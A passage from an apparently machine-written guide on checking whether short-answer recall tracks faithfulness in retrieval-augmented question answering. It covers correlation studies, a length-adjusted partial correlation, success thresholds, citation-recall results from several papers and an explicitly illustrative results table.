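Adding very weak systems causes the opposite problem. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, tested 15 models on questions about long sets of documents written by a language model. GPT-4o judged whether each answer included every point in the gold answer, which they call recall, and whether the documents contained every point in the answer, which they call K-Precision. Here K-Precision is a yes-or-no verdict rather than a share of words.

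Across the 15 models, recall and K-Precision have a correlation of 0.89, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.96. Much of that correlation comes from the gap between strong and weak models, with K-Precision ranging from 45.0% for Phi-3.5-MoE to 86.7% for GPT-4o. Among the eight models with K-Precision between 70% and 79%, the correlation is only 0.31. Mistral Small scores 5.5 points higher than Command R+ on K-Precision but 6.3 points lower on recall.

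Eight models are too few to estimate the lower figure precisely, and no person labelled the answers for faithfulness. Patel and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts only on overall accuracy, where the two agreed on 91 of 100 answers. Still, an evaluator choosing between two good systems needs to know how the score behaves among good systems, so the validation study should include several that are about as close in quality as the ones the evaluator will compare.

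### Holding length constant

Because longer answers tend to have higher recall but lower faithfulness, length can hide a real link between the two. The partial correlation estimates what the link would be if all the answers had the same length:

*r*(RF, length fixed) = (*r*RF − *r*RL × *r*FL) / √((1 − *r*RL²)(1 − *r*FL²))

Suppose recall has a correlation of 0.10 with faithfulness and 0.30 with answer length, while faithfulness has a correlation of −0.40 with answer length. The partial correlation between recall and faithfulness, controlling for length, is (0.10 + 0.12) / √(0.91 × 0.84), or 0.25, which is more than twice the raw correlation.

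The formula assumes that length has a roughly linear effect. A more direct check is to ask every system for answers of about 100 words and repeat the comparison. Cutting existing answers off at 100 words is a poor substitute, since it removes whatever a system put last.

An evaluator who will use the score on answers of very different lengths should rely on the unadjusted figure, because it shows how the score will perform in practice. The adjusted figure helps explain why.

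### A first test on public labels

Before paying annotators, an evaluator can calculate short-answer recall on answers that people have already labelled. McGill-NLP's *instruct-qa*, the public repository for Adlakha and colleagues' study, provides the human annotations and the models' responses as separate downloads. The annotations are in separate folders for correctness and faithfulness, with a file for each dataset and model. The Apache 2 licence allows reuse.

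The repository's instructions don't list the fields in those files, so the evaluator should first check that each record has the question, the answer, the passage and the gold answer. If the gold answers are missing, the evaluator can find them by looking up the questions in the original datasets.

The answers need to come from the annotation files. The separate download of responses contains answers the models wrote from retrieved passages, but the faithfulness labels belong to answers written from gold passages. Matching the labels to the downloaded answers by question would attach them to the wrong text.

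The rest is a short script that applies normalised strict match to each answer, converts "fully" supported to 1 and the other labels to 0, and correlates the two columns. It makes sense to calculate the correlation only for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, because TopiOCQA's 11-word gold answers rarely appear word for word. That should leave around 360 answers, so a correlation of 0.20 would have an interval of about 0.10 to 0.30, before allowing for repeated questions. Flan-T5's answers are often only a few words long, so the evaluator should also report the result without them.

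This test could take an afternoon, but its result would not be conclusive. The models date from 2023 or earlier, every answer came from a passage chosen because it contained the evidence, and four models are too few for a system-level correlation. About 80 of the 544 answers were not fully supported, so the result depends heavily on those few answers. A correlation near zero would be a good reason not to rely on the score for individual answers, while a high one would justify the larger study.

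### Deciding in advance what counts as success

The evaluator should write down the required results before seeing the labels. Otherwise it is easy to find some subset of systems or questions on which the score looks good. No standard cut-offs exist, but these would be reasonable:

| Intended use | Required result |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems | The 95% interval for the system-level correlation lies entirely above 0.7, and recall favours the more faithful system in at least nine out of ten pairs that the human labels clearly separate |
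| Flagging single answers | At least half of the answers without the gold string are unfaithful, and they include at least 80% of all unfaithful answers |
| Neither | Any other result |

The observed correlation would have to be above 0.96 to meet the requirement for ranking with six systems, but about 0.9 would be enough with 15. The requirement about pairs guards against a high correlation that comes only from a few very weak systems.

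Sometimes the evaluator needs little or no annotation to rule out using the score to flag unfaithful answers. If 85% of answers are faithful and 60% contain the gold answer, the score flags 40 of every 100 answers, and at most 15 of those 40 (37.5%) can be unfaithful, which is below the required half. At a correlation of 0.20, only about 24% of the flagged answers would be unfaithful, so a reviewer would read about three faithful answers for each unfaithful one. The score would also miss more than a third of the unfaithful answers.

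A score that fails both requirements can still measure how often a system supplies the requested fact. A pass applies only to systems and questions similar to those tested. A new model that answers more from memory, or a new prompt that encourages refusals, could change how well the score agrees with human judgement.

### How other papers report the same count

Two papers on citation use the same kind of count as short-answer recall and call it correctness. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which a system has to cite passages for what it writes. ALCE's correctness score on ASQA is the share of gold short answers that appear word for word in the response.

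Citation recall measures support separately. A statement passes if it has at least one citation and a checking model decides that the cited passages, taken together, entail it. Citation recall is the share of statements that pass.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, keep the same separation for models that cite documents from memory, without retrieval. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic questions and answers that link facts to document titles. The table gives some of the ASQA results from both papers. The citation scores aren't directly comparable because the papers use different checking models and collections.

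| Study | System | Gold answers contained (%) | Citation recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT, five passages | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT, five passages, best of four answers | 40.2 | 84.8 |
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT, no passages, citations added afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4.1, no retrieval | 52.7 | 24.0 |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | Trained 7B model, no retrieval | 27.6 | 31.1 |

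Taking away ChatGPT's passages lowered the share of gold answers by 2.1 points and citation recall by 46.9 points. An evaluator who saw only the share of gold answers could think ChatGPT was about equally faithful with and without the passages. GPT-4.1 included nearly twice as many gold answers as the small trained model but had lower citation recall. The set-up partly explains the lower recall, because the researchers could restrict the trained model to titles that exist but not GPT-4.1.

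For the "best of four" row, Gao and colleagues generated four answers and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised citation recall by 11.2 points but barely changed the share of gold answers. Using the same score to select and grade answers exaggerates the gain, but people who checked a sample of sentences also found that citation recall improved, from 74.7% to 79.3%. Overall, Gao and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 between human and automatic judgements of citation recall.

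Citation recall also differs slightly from faithfulness. A statement fails if the system cites the wrong passage, even if another passage it received supports the statement. A system can also score almost perfectly by copying the first two sentences of the top passage and citing it. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the correctness score was low, which is a good reason to always report both citation recall and correctness.

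A more recent paper, *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026), adds a measure of invented material for the same reason. Its example is a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The evidence gives the year as 1889. One answer repeats this, then adds how long construction took and how many iron parts and rivets were used, none of which the evidence mentions. Any score based only on whether "1889" appears counts this answer as a success.

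They therefore report an answer hallucination rate, the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence doesn't support. With a Qwen3-8B model, their method scored only 2.1 points higher on recall than the strongest earlier system they tested, but its hallucination rate was 10.7 points lower (21.2% against 32.0%). Their recall counts relevant words from the evidence rather than gold short answers, so the 2.1-point gain is not a gain in short-answer recall.

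GPT-4o-mini judged which answers contained unsupported claims. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave almost the same rate of such answers for the Qwen3-8B system (21.1%) and a lower rate for a system built on Llama2-13B (24.1%, against 27.7% from GPT-4o-mini). The two models could have flagged different answers and still produced similar rates, so a sample of human labels would be a stronger check. The rate also tends to rise with answer length, so it is useful to report the share of supported statements as well.

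### A results table and a careful sentence

The table below uses made-up figures for two systems on the 3,610 questions of the Natural Questions test set. The margins are 95% intervals.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Short-answer recall, with passages | 62% ± 1.6 | 58% ± 1.6 |
| Short-answer recall, without passages | 44% ± 1.6 | 43% ± 1.6 |
| Questions declined | 2% | 7% |
| Average answer length | 140 words | 90 words |
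| Answers with every statement supported (200 labelled by people) | 71% ± 6.3 | 84% ± 5.1 |

A note under the table should give the matching rule, the prompt, the length limit, the retriever and the date of the source collection. From the recall figures alone, the evaluator could write:

> With retrieved passages, 62% of System A's answers and 58% of System B's contained a listed gold answer. We did not use this score to judge whether the passages supported the rest of each answer.

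With the human labels, you can also report that annotators found full support for 71% of a sample of System A's answers and 84% of System B's. System A has higher recall but is less faithful here. Recall alone would not have justified calling System A more faithful, and the claim would also have been false.

If the score meets the requirement for ranking, the evaluator can describe higher recall as evidence of greater faithfulness. The report should then give the validation result next to the claim, for example "in 15 similar systems, recall correlated with human faithfulness ratings at 0.90 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.97)".
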